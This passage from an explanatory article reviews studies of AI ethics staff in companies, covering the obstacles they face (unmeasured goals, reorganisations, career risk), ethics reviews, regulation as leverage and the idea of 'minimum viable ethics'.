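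Targets were a second obstacle. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of preventing harm were hard to measure. Engineers shown a fairness toolkit asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The ethics worker often had no answer. The practitioners who helped design the checklist had good reason to distrust pass marks, but an engineer whose other goals all have numbers may not act on one that doesn't. A team can deal with this by setting its own threshold for each product and writing down why.

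Frequent reorganisations were a third obstacle. An intern had three bosses in three months, and other workers lost the contacts they relied on for influence. People who spoke up also feared for their careers, and several said the risk was greatest for colleagues from marginalised groups. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower, without protection.

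Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements. So the interviews may miss the worst cases, as well as contented employees who had nothing to report. But the findings are consistent with a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

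Speaking up through the proper channels may also achieve little. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a designer he calls Francine, whose company sold software to an organisation involved in harming migrant families at a border. She and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to helping this client. A senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work. Wong concludes that researchers should spend less effort on tools for individuals and more on changing the procedures, laws and working conditions that determine whether anyone listens to people like Francine.

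### What gets managers to act

Some companies have changed those procedures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 US-based people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At the more advanced companies, a product team had to pass an ethics review before release, alongside its privacy and security reviews. Some of these reviews began as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to find willing teams, and became compulsory once senior managers supported them. Some of those managers read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower ones for later versions.

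Law, or the expectation of it, also gets managers' attention. Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies, created specialist posts and built up internal oversight before a new rule took effect. Practitioners used the prospect of regulation to argue for resources. In the four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, privacy always came first, probably because privacy law was already in force. Some teams also got support for work on explaining their models once customers asked for it.

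This evidence counts against the view that company ethics work is only ethics washing, but it is weaker evidence of how far the changes go. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had much more control over measuring problems than over getting them fixed. One team built a fairness measure into its company's main testing system, but a participant said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. At a company with well-defined review procedures, an applied scientist was told that a major product would ship in three months regardless of what the scientist found.

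Ahlawat and colleagues call the result *minimum viable ethics*, after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release. Ethics staff succeed when they can present a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a looming scandal. The team behind the ranking program could probably get time to fix an impact ratio that might lead to a lawsuit, but would find it harder to get time to discuss whether employers should rank people by how closely they resemble past staff.

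A legal duty does not guarantee proper support either. In a few studies of finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to do it. Selbst, a co-author of the review, had predicted something similar, that firms would reshape legal duties to suit their routines. If companies act partly because they expect a law, they may have less reason to prepare now that Europe has postponed its high-risk rules and Colorado has repealed its AI Act. The studies in the review are too old to show whether this has happened.

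Support from managers also depends on the managers keeping their jobs and having money to spend. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after the interviews.

Even a determined manager controls only one company, which matters more as companies build products on models they buy from others. If the provider of the ranking program switched to a language model bought from another company, it might know little about how the developer had trained the model, and the employer might hold the records of applicants' sex. The provider's ethics staff would then need the cooperation of both the developer and the employer to run a fairness test. Most of the studies in the review concern older predictive systems, and researchers have hardly begun to study the companies that develop the most capable models.
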